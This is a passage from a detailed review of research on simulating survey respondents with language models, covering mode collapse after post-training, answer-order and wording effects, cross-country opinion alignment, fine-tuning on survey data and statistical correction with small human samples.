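Post-training made emulation much worse in all three pairs and improved direct estimation in two. The contrast was clearest in the larger Olmo model, which after post-training stated the distribution of opinion more accurately but reproduced it much less accurately when it answered as one person at a time. An emulation error of 0.43 equals the error from assigning everyone to the most popular answer on a question where 57% of people choose it.

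The wording of the replies also shows mode collapse. On average, two replies from a base model to the same question shared 1% to 2% of their two-word phrases, compared with 14% to 24% for the post-trained models.

The base models' own results were modest. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.271, slightly better than the larger Olmo base model's 0.274. Emulation beat equal shares in only 11 of the 21 combinations of base model and population on total variation distance, but in 20 on Wasserstein distance, so the simulated answers were often close to the right point on the scale. Part of the base models' lead probably comes from their varied replies, which can avoid confident mistakes even if a model has learned little about opinion.

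The base and post-trained models also received different prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. The base models continued an interview, while the post-trained models were told to answer as a person with a certain attribute, which may invite a typical answer. The researchers could have given both versions the same interview text, since post-trained models can continue an interview, although some difference is hard to avoid because base models don't reliably follow instructions. In an extra test that used the probabilities of the answer letters, the base versions of Qwen3 did better than the post-trained versions at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the prompts differed there too.

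All six models are small by current standards, and outsiders can't run the same comparison on the most capable models without their base versions. The questions cover a single topic, on which opinion follows party lines. The survey answers are from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may be real change in opinion. That affects both versions of each model, so the size of the errors is less certain than the comparison between versions.

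### How agreement within groups widens the gap between them

Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared the distances each model put between the six groups with the real distances. The base models shrank them to between 66% and 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models enlarged them to between 2.0 and 2.2 times their real size.

Too little variety within groups can by itself widen the gaps between them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and post-training squares the odds of each answer, so that 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4. Support becomes 69% in the first group and 31% in the second, and the gap grows from 20 points to 38. If both groups lean the same way, with real support at 80% and 70%, squaring the odds gives 94% and 84%, so the gap hardly changes. Raising the odds to a higher power would shrink the gap, because both groups would approach 100%. A model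 with this fault would therefore exaggerate differences between groups whose majorities disagree, but hide them when the majorities agree.

The ratios probably understate how much the base models shrank the differences, because sampling noise makes simulated groups look further apart than the model places them. With 100 replies per group, two groups with identical opinions, spread evenly over four answers, would still appear to differ by about 0.10. This noise matters much less for the post-trained models, whose replies hardly vary, so small samples can't explain the doubling.

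There is weaker evidence that the base models better reproduced which groups resemble each other. The simulated distances between groups had a rank correlation with the real distances of 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. But the correlations for the larger Olmo base and post-trained models were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.59, and each correlation comes from only 15 pairs of groups.

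The results also suggest a partial explanation for the large errors about conservatives in other studies. The base models' emulation error was at most 0.02 higher for very conservative people than for very liberal people, while the post-trained models' error was 0.04 to 0.20 higher. Political bias could explain the larger gap, but mode collapse alone would have a similar effect. The very conservative respondents disagreed with one another more than the very liberal ones did, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will be wrong about more people in a divided group than in a united one.

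### An assistant playing a character, or simply less variety

Grief-Albert and colleagues explain the collapse using the persona selection model, a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. A base model learns from text by many kinds of people and can write like any of them. Post-training steers it towards one character, the helpful assistant. When a researcher then asks for a Republican's answer, the model produces an assistant's impression of a Republican instead of drawing on the variety of Republicans in its training text. Because they come from one character, these impressions are likely to be similar each time and somewhat stereotyped. The theory also fits the finding that models do better when asked directly to estimate the distribution of opinion, since a helpful assistant would answer a factual question about the public with the best information available.

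A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all of a model's output less varied, with no assistant character involved. The example with squared odds shows that this could produce both mode collapse and exaggerated differences between groups.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest two ways to decide between these explanations. Researchers could test a model after each stage of post-training to see when the variety disappears. They could also examine its internal calculations to see whether its answers for different groups pass through a shared representation. If the model plays every group as the assistant, the assistant should be detectable in all of them, which the simpler explanation does not predict.

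Comparing each group's most popular answer before and after post-training would also help. A general loss of variety makes common answers more common, but it should rarely change which answer comes first. If the assistant's picture of a group is inaccurate, a rare view could become the most popular answer.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, already provides a partial test, because raising it should reverse a simple loss of variety. The researchers set it to 1.5 for the post-trained models (1 leaves the probabilities unchanged), and the replies still collapsed. This is only weak evidence for the assistant theory, because a strong loss of variety would survive that setting. In a choice between two answers, a temperature of 1.5 reduces a probability of 99% only to 96%. Much higher temperatures tend to make the text incoherent.

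### Answer order, labels and wording

Some apparent agreement comes from the format of the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. When they shuffled the answers so that each one appeared under every letter, they found that all the models had a substantial bias towards the letter A, which was strongest in the smaller models.

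Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 80% whatever the question. It would appear to show 80% approval if "approve" is answer A and 20% if "approve" is answer B. A researcher who used only one order would report a large majority that doesn't exist. Averaging the two orders removes the bias, but the resulting 50% contains no information about opinion.

The base models' real results were much like this. After the researchers averaged over the possible orders, the answers were almost evenly split on every question, even those on which nearly everyone gives the same reply, such as whether a person has given birth in the past year. Post-trained models varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its results were nearer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

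These findings cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about whose opinions models reflect. A model that gives every answer an equal share will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these were the age group and marital group whose answers were furthest from an even split. A model's apparent resemblance to a group may therefore mostly reflect how evenly that group is divided. The problem applies to the probabilities that older models assigned to answer letters when they weren't given personas, so it doesn't discredit tests that use written answers or stated percentages.

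People are sensitive to wording and order too, so a perfect simulation would show the same effects. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed Pew questions in five ways known to affect people's answers. For example, they reversed the order of the answer options, or replaced a neutral question with one that began "Wouldn't you agree". They also made changes that people mostly ignore, such as typing errors and scrambled letters inside words. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

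No model reacted as people do to all five changes, and every model reacted to at least some of the typing errors or scrambled words. Post-trained versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people, but more sensitive to typing errors and scrambling. In the 29 cases where a typing error or scrambling significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger for the post-trained one 23 times, and it was 81% larger on average. The models that best matched the real distribution of opinion were not the ones that reacted most like people. Tjuatja and colleagues did not ask a new sample of people the altered questions, so the comparison with people relies on earlier psychological research. Still, the results give survey designers good reason not to use simulated respondents to choose between two wordings.

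Rating scales may add to the bunching. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that models tend to give too narrow a range of answers when asked for a number, and questions whether the fault lies in the models or the method. It proposes converting written replies into ratings according to their meaning. But written replies alone do not prevent bunching. The post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested saw no answer options, and their written replies still bunched together. A similarity score can also count one reply partly towards several ratings, which would widen the distribution even if all the replies were nearly identical.

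### Better matches for individuals and worse distributions

A researcher might try to fix these problems by adjusting the prompt until more of the simulated people give the same answers as their real counterparts, but this can make the estimated distribution less accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a policy. With one prompt, a model misclassifies 20 supporters and 20 opponents, so it is right about 60 people and estimates support at exactly 50%. With another prompt, it misclassifies 30 opponents and no supporters. It is right about 70 people but estimates support at 80%, because the errors no longer cancel out.

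Huang and Lee's *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports a real case of this conflict. Three post-trained models answered two questions about vaccines in the role of 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey, using personas with six traits. The researchers varied where the person's party appeared in the persona and whether the prompt was casual or resembled a formal survey record. They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which counts larger misses more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

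On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's individual agreement by 0.078, but it also raised the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions by 0.038, from about 0.37. The same prompt reduced that distance by 0.074 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 0.088 for Gemini 3 Flash, so a researcher who had tested it only on either of those models would not have known that it increased the distance for Claude.

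Some of the gains in agreement were also less useful than they appeared, because kappa can rise without the errors shrinking. It compares the errors with those expected by chance from the average and spread of the answers, so it can rise when a model's answers become more varied. Kappa rose in 23 of Huang and Lee's 24 comparisons between prompts, but in 8 of those 23 the average squared error rose too.

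The two goals usually didn't conflict, though. The prompt changes clearly affected the distribution in 17 comparisons and improved it in 15 of them. When the question was whether vaccines are safe, a formal prompt with party placed first brought the distribution closer to the real one for every model. With two questions and 340 people, the study can't establish how often the goals conflict, but it shows that researchers need to check both.

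With the original casual prompt, the models made very different errors. Among the real participants, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree, and the variance of its answers was 26% of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of them would disagree, and its variance was 164% of the real variance. On a five-point scale, Claude's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. It probably predicted that many Republicans would distrust vaccines, though few of them expressed distrust.

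Claude's result is hard to explain as a loss of variety alone, because that would make a view held by 4% of people even rarer, unless the model had already learned a badly mistaken distribution. The result fits better with a stereotype of Republicans, which the assistant theory would predict, but the experiment was not designed to test that theory. The result also shows that a simulation can have too much variety overall because it pushes the parties apart.

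All three models almost never chose "neither agree nor disagree", although a quarter of people did. On the question about oversight, however, the models chose the middle option too often, so they don't avoid middle answers in general. Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose "neither" when they have no opinion, while the models infer a view from each persona. If so, simulated publics will contain too few undecided people.

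### Varied personas and stable results

Another possible remedy is to make the simulated people more varied from the start. Jahn and colleagues' study of plant-based meat compared three ways of doing this. The simplest used one prompt to generate a whole batch of respondents, an iterative method built them one after another, and a two-stage method first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample.

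The researchers scored how consistently each method reproduced its own results across the survey's three waves.

| Sample | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch | 0.59 |
| Iterative | 0.75 |
| Two-stage | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The two-stage samples were almost as consistent as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every case, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. The human samples are an imperfect benchmark because they came from Prolific, an opt-in platform. Still, they agreed closely with one another, so random variation among the people sampled can't explain most of the gap.

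Demographic traits and broad preferences were the most stable part of the synthetic data, while opinions of particular products and the relationships between answers varied more from wave to wave. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) report a related tendency after comparing five AI systems with 420 programmers and software developers in Silicon Valley. The systems produced plausible data, but their answers leaned towards replicability and harmony.

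### Why some simulations exaggerate groups and others compress them

The digital twins that Chapekis and colleagues tested for Pew exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's Senate forecast and its earlier THESEUS system made some groups too similar. One hypothesis is that the direction of the error depends on whether the researcher collects a single answer from each simulated person or a probability for every possible answer.

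Suppose a model estimates that each Republican has a 70% chance of supporting a policy and each Democrat a 30% chance. If it always gives the more likely answer, estimated support will be 100% among Republicans and 0% among Democrats. If the researcher averages the probabilities instead, estimated support will be 70% and 30%. If the model states more cautious probabilities, such as 60% and 40%, the gap will shrink from 40 points to 20. The same information about the public can therefore make the groups look too far apart, about right or too close together.

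Verasight's experiments fit this hypothesis. GPT-5.2 chose one answer per person and greatly exaggerated the gap between rich and poor people's experience of health care, while GPT-5.4 assigned probabilities to the answers in THESEUS and made the parties too similar. But the company also changed the model, the questions and the source of the personas between these tests.

In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the base models also gave one answer at a time, but they shrank the differences between groups. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that collecting single answers is enough to exaggerate those differences. Collecting single answers probably exaggerates them only when post-training has already made the answers within each group too uniform.

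The personas may explain the THESEUS result better. Verasight used a separate statistical model to predict each political trait, such as party or 2024 vote, from a person's demographic traits and location. Unless something linked these predictions, they would often have contradicted one another. In a demographic group split evenly between the parties and between the candidates, independent predictions would give half of the Democrats a vote for Donald Trump. A language model that used both traits would place those Democrats near the middle, so the parties would look too similar even if the language model made no mistake.

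This explanation also fits a result that Verasight calls paradoxical. THESEUS's estimates for Democrats and Republicans were too close to an even split, but its estimates for Black voters, young people and college graduates, who also lean strongly to one side, did not have this problem. Race, age and education came directly from the census records, while party was predicted. If overcautious probabilities were the cause, they should have affected all of these groups. The Senate forecast drew its personas from a table of estimated combinations of traits, so it could have had a similar weakness, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

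The type of question can also affect whether a simulation exaggerates or shrinks the gap between parties. If 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans vote for a Democratic candidate, the real gap is 90 points, so a simulation can exaggerate it by at most 10 points but could shrink it by far more. On a policy where the real gap is 30 points, a simulation could easily do either. Some of the difference between Pew's results and Verasight's may therefore come from comparing general opinions with votes.

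An experiment could separate these explanations by asking one model the same questions under four conditions. The simulated people would either choose one answer or assign probabilities, and their political traits would come either from real respondents or from separate predictions. If the way of collecting answers is responsible, switching to probabilities should shrink the gaps between groups even when the traits are real. If the personas are responsible, using predicted traits should shrink the gaps under both methods. Grief-Albert and colleagues may already have the data for part of this test, because their models produced percentages for the same groups, but the published ratios of simulated to real differences cover only the written replies.

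## Surveys across countries and languages

Most tests of simulated opinion use American surveys, and much of models' training text is in English. By default, models' answers are closest to opinion in the United States and a limited number of other countries, many of them Western. Naming a country in the prompt usually improves the match, but it can also produce a national stereotype.

### How the tests work

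The World Values Survey, an academic project, supplies most of the human answers used for comparison. Its latest round ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries and territories, most with samples of about 1,000 people or more. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys are the other main source. Researchers ask a model the same questions, either as written, with a country named in the prompt, or in another language. They compare the model's distribution of answers with each country's, and score each country by the average similarity across all the questions.

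In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues introduced an approach that later studies followed. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,203 Pew questions and 353 from the World Values Survey, and tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also overstated how much people within a country agree. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

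When the model was prompted to respond as someone from a particular country would, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country, but they could still be badly wrong. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When prompted to respond as someone from Russia would, it gave 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians hold that view, the same share as in the United States. It gave 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

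Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, which often misrepresent what the model has learned about opinion. Some of the false consensus may therefore come from the method.

### What an average alignment of 0.8621 means

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models to state percentages for 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They scored each answer with Wasserstein similarity, which is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the answer scale. GPT-5 had the highest average across the 66 countries, at 0.8621.

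GPT-5's average error was 13.8% of the length of the scale, or about 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. With four ordered answers, people in its estimate would have to move an average of 0.41 steps to match the real distribution. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it was right about 86% of people. Scores on this measure also tend to be high, since even an estimate that gives every answer an equal share can score above 0.9.

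GPT-5 also received no country name for this score. It gave one distribution per question, which the researchers compared with all 66 countries. The average therefore measures how close its default answers are to opinion around the world, not how well it can estimate opinion in a particular country. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another support a policy. A model that always answers 50% would score 0.90 for both, higher than GPT-5's average, but its answers would not show that a majority supports the policy in only one of the countries.

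The scores also varied widely between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar, so its average error was about twice as large for Egypt and Myanmar as for the United States.

The models look even weaker against a simple baseline. Liu and colleagues averaged the real answers across countries and used that average as the estimate for each country. It was closer than DeepSeek-R1 to actual opinion in most countries, and three of the other models did not beat it in any country. The average includes each country's own answers, but one country in 66 makes little difference. Some high scores also look less impressive beside the baseline. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, but the world average scored higher, so the model's high score probably reflects how typical Chilean opinion is.

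### Naming the country and changing the language

Liu and colleagues found that changing the language helped, whereas the 2023 study did not. The table gives the average score of their eight models for three countries.

| Prompt | China | Germany | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.863 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.864 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.868 |
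| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.873 |

For China and Germany, using the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. Using Spanish made almost no difference for Uruguay, probably because many other countries share the language.

The benefit was much less consistent for GPT-5, the newest model in the test. Once the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language raised its score by about 0.02 for Japan and Vietnam. The score rose by no more than 0.003 for China, Germany, South Korea and Uruguay, and fell by 0.01 for Brazil.

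Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found even less benefit from language alone. They asked four newer models 101 questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries, and measured how much closer each prompt brought the model's answer to real opinion, compared with its default answer in English. Positive numbers in the table mean that the answer moved closer. The default answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from real opinion on the same scale.

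| Model | Local language only | Answer as if from the country | Predict how someone there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved three of the four models slightly further from the views of that language's speakers. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did equally well when playing a role. The gains were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where default answers were already closer to public opinion. For these countries, Qwen3's predictions were less accurate than its default answers.

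Part of the disagreement about language may come from how the researchers collected answers. Wedgwood and colleagues had each model choose one answer. If changing the language raises a model's estimate of support from 30% to 40%, its stated percentages will show the change, but its single answer will probably still be "oppose". The two studies also covered different countries and models.

Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without making them more representative. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the prompt's language shifts the position a model treats as politically neutral, but the difference between any two languages can shrink or reverse depending on the topic.

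### Errors in Chile and in 64 countries

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated respondents with 1,482 randomly sampled Chileans surveyed face to face in August and September 2024. Four models answered 16 questions as each person, once given only demographic traits and once also given political interest and ideology. In the best results, three models matched 94% of individuals' answers on trust in political parties, and two matched 89% on trust in Congress.

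The models probably achieved this by giving everyone the same answer. The study also reports precision, the share of a model's predictions of each answer that were right, apparently averaged with each answer weighted by how many real people gave it. If a model always predicts an answer that 94% of people give, its precision is 0.94 for that answer and zero for the rest, so the weighted average is 0.94², or about 0.884. The published figure for all three models is 0.883, and rounding in the 94% can account for the difference. The figures for Congress fit the same pattern, since 0.893² is 0.797.

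If so, the models were only 6 points off on trust in parties, but they left out the minority entirely. They did well on this question because most Chileans agreed. They did much worse on whether democracy is always preferable and whether the economy would improve. The published scores for those two questions count matching answers, so they don't show whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

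*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models' predictions of life satisfaction, using data from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. The models received a detailed profile of each person, including income, health, religion and country, and predicted their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The average error was 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions trained on other respondents' answers.

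The models overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, especially in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, the real differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points lower to 1.0 point higher, while the models' estimated differences were mostly within half a point either way. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models put them at about the same level or lower.

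Newer models still give too narrow a range of answers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models and 93,901 people. Within income groups, the standard deviations of the models' answers were 24% to 60% too small, though the models' answers generally varied more for poorer people, as the real answers do. Regressions trained on the real answers also reduced the spread, so some of the narrowing comes from predicting one likely answer per person.

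### Whether a shortage of text explains the errors

The usual explanation is that models estimate opinion less accurately in countries that contribute less text to their training. The most direct support comes from the well-being study, in which models made smaller errors for countries with higher incomes, more development and wider internet access. All the models that Liu and colleagues tested also did poorly on Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh.

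But neither study measured how much text about each country the models had learned from, and internet access is correlated with many other differences between rich and poor countries. All the methods in the well-being study, including the regressions, made their largest errors about dissatisfied people, so countries with more dissatisfied people would tend to have larger errors even if the models had learned equally well about every country. A better test would be whether the gap between the models' error and a regression's error is larger for countries with less text about them.

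Some countries also don't fit the explanation. China produces an enormous amount of text, yet its opinions were far from the default answers of all eight models, including DeepSeek's. Slovakia and Mongolia, which produce far less, were among the closest. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a default answer can be close to a country's opinion by coincidence. But they show that ranking countries by their closeness to default answers is a poor test of the explanation.

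Post-training may be another cause. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested a 70-billion-parameter model at several stages of training, using simulated respondents from 12 countries. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 122% of the real figure. After the first stage of post-training it fell to 59%, and a gap appeared between Western and other countries. Further training on survey answers widened the gap, leaving 11% of the real standard deviation for Nigeria and 70% to 87% for the Western countries. The Nigerian figure is imprecise because the test used only six questions. A smaller model showed little gap at any stage. A shortage of text in the original training can't fully explain a gap that appears later, although the examples used in post-training may also favour some countries.

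Poor results can also come from a prompt that doesn't explain the answer scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated people from 30 countries in the European Social Survey with two small models. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the main model ranked the countries almost backwards (a correlation of −0.82 with the real ranking). In the survey, 1 meant strong agreement, but the prompt said only that the scale ran from 1 to 5. The model ranked countries in the wrong direction on 11 of 42 questions, and 10 of these had reversed scales like this one. Labelling the ends of the scale in words largely solved the problem, so the model had learned something about the differences between countries.

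Differences in how divided countries are can also distort comparisons, because a simulation that gives everyone the most popular answer is wrong about more people in a divided country than in a united one. This can't explain all the differences between countries. Bang and colleagues' measure of how many respondents a model is worth adjusts for how divided opinion is, and models still did better in the United States and Western Europe.

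Translation seems unlikely to be the main cause, since most of these tests gave the models English questions. Poor translation in the original survey could still make real answers less comparable between countries. Small models built for Arabic, Hindi and Russian also did not beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini in Wedgwood and colleagues' prediction test, though this may be due more to their size than to their knowledge of the language.

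None of these studies tested the effect of survey mode, meaning whether people answer face to face, by phone or online. The mode could matter most for sensitive questions. For example, GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported. The model may have underestimated their trust, or some respondents may have been reluctant to express distrust to an interviewer.

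For a country without a recent survey, answers from neighbouring countries may be a better guide than a model. In the European data, Wang estimated each country's average answer from the averages of other countries in its region. These regional estimates had a typical error of 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the main model, and ranked countries at least as well. Larger models may narrow this gap, especially with properly labelled scales, but Wang did not test them.

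## Combining model answers with real survey answers

Real survey answers can show where a model's estimates are wrong, which richer personas and better prompts don't do. Researchers can train a model on past survey results, or they can interview a small sample of people about the question at hand and use their answers to correct the model's estimate. Training improves accuracy even on questions and groups that the model has not seen, though a large error remains. Correction removes most of the model's bias, but in tests so far the corrected estimates have usually been little better than estimates from the interviews alone.

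### Training on past survey results

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task, in this case predicting how a group answered a survey question. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave base models a question, its answer options and a description of a group, such as people who live in the South. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters with the group's real answers, then adjusted the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

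Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/m(a))

Here p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, and m(a) is the model's probability for that answer. The sum is zero when the two distributions match. It grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to a common answer, so training directly penalises false consensus. If 20% of the group strongly supports a policy and the model gives that answer a probability of 5%, the answer adds 0.20 × ln(4) = 0.28 to the sum. At a probability of 1%, it adds 0.60.

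The training data covered 3,229 Pew questions and 22 American groups. Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for their largest model, Llama 3 70B.

| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
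| Before fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning removed 41% of the avoidable error on the Pew questions and 50% on the General Social Survey. Llama 2 7B, a model a tenth of the size, was barely more accurate at first than assuming equal shares for every answer. Fine-tuning reduced its error on the Pew questions to 0.106, lower than that of a large model that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also improved estimates for groups missing from the training data, such as age groups, by nearly as much as for groups included in it.

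The best model's error was still about three times what sampling alone would produce. More training data would reduce the error slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that another of their models, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times as much to reduce its distance on the Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from correcting the known faults of answer-letter probabilities. A harder test would compare the fine-tuned models with a leading chatbot that states percentages.

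In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of training on the World Values Survey. Their models learned from 150 questions in 46 countries and then predicted answers to other questions, in other countries, or both. As a check, the researchers also replaced the country in each prompt with a random one. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B.

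| Test | Before fine-tuning | After, random country named | After, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, new African countries | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

Most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mainly learned what survey answers usually look like, and very little about how countries differ on new questions. Cao and colleagues also found that all their models, fine-tuned or not, predicted answers that were too similar across countries. On a separate set of Pew surveys, fine-tuning raised the share of questions on which this model identified a country's most popular answer from about 46% to 57%.

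Later projects have used more data. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 2.9 million answers from participants in social science experiments. On new experiments, the models' error was 26% to 30% lower than that of GPT-4o, now an old model.

Fine-tuning is least reliable when opinion has changed. If 60% of people supported a policy in the training surveys and 45% support it today, the model has learned an outdated figure, and only new interviews would reveal the change. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their models can follow changing opinions. Opinion on an issue that arises after training is even harder to predict, because the model has to infer it from older questions that may only seem similar.

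### Correcting the model with a small sample

Correction doesn't require the model to be right. The method, called prediction-powered inference, adapts an older technique from survey statistics. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace its modern form to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). A researcher first has the model predict the answers of a very large sample of people whose traits are known, for example from a census survey. The researcher then interviews a small random sample and has the model predict those people's answers too. The corrected estimate is

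average model answer in the large sample + average of (human answer − model answer) in the small sample

Suppose the model predicts that 62% of the large sample support a policy. Among 200 real people, it predicts 58% support, but 50% support it. The model was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (50 − 58) = 54%.

The estimate is higher than the 50% found in the interviews because the model predicted less support among these 200 people than in the whole population. The sample probably contains, by chance, too few of the kinds of people who tend to support the policy, and the extra 4 points adjust for that. The model's bias cancels out, so if all its predictions had been 10 points higher, the result would still be 72 + (50 − 68) = 54%.

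How much of that 4-point adjustment to use depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, multiply the model's answers by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate in the example 50 + λ × (62 − 58). With a very large number of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_m + λ²σ_m²)/n

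where n is the number of real people, σ_h and σ_m are the standard deviations of the human and model answers, and ρ is the correlation between them. The best weight is λ = ρσ_h/σ_m. It reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times that of the interviews alone, so n people become worth n/(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.5, combining the model's answers with those of 200 people gives the same precision as surveying about 267 people (200/0.75), and the margin of error on a 50% share falls from 6.9 points to 6.0. If the model's answers vary as much as the human ones, the best weight for them is also 0.5, and the estimate in the example becomes 52%. Giving them full weight would not improve precision, and at lower correlations it would be worse than ignoring the model. The benefit falls quickly as the correlation drops. At 0.2, the figure that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the combined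 estimate is only as precise as a survey of 208 people.

### How much correction has gained in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested correction on a diet survey and two Pew questions, one about people's standard of living compared with their parents' and one about the Supreme Court. They used small models with four kinds of prompting or fine-tuning. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. With 100 real answers and the best weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

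This result comes mostly from the 100 people interviewed. The best weight for the model's answers averaged 0.3 on the question about living standards and only 0.05 on the one about the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimate was close to a plain average of the interviews. On these two questions, using the model's answers was equivalent to interviewing between one and six more people. Giving the model full weight reduced precision as much as discarding 14% to 62% of the interviews would have.

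Wei and Zhu ran a larger test with 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another survey. For the large sample, they used over 3 million census survey records for each set of questions. On the opinion questions, the best language model increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8%, compared with 7.5% for statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the survey. The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so those gains are equivalent to about 100 and 270 extra interviews.

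This result is probably modest in part because the census records used for the large sample include age, education, occupation and income but not party, the most useful trait. A researcher can use a trait only if both samples include it, so a detailed persona doesn't help if nobody has collected those details for the wider population.

A language model has a clearer advantage when no earlier answers exist. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as those of a statistical model trained on data from nearly 1,000 people. But health is more closely related to age and income than most opinions are, so the advantage may be smaller on a new political question.

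Correction works better than fine-tuning when opinion changes. If a model still predicts the old figure of 60% agreement for everyone, but 45% of the real sample agree, the corrected estimate is 60 + (45 − 60) = 45%. The model may no longer be useful on a new issue, or after people have changed sides, because its predictions may no longer correlate with individual answers. The method also can't correct nonresponse bias in the human sample.

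### Groups too small to correct

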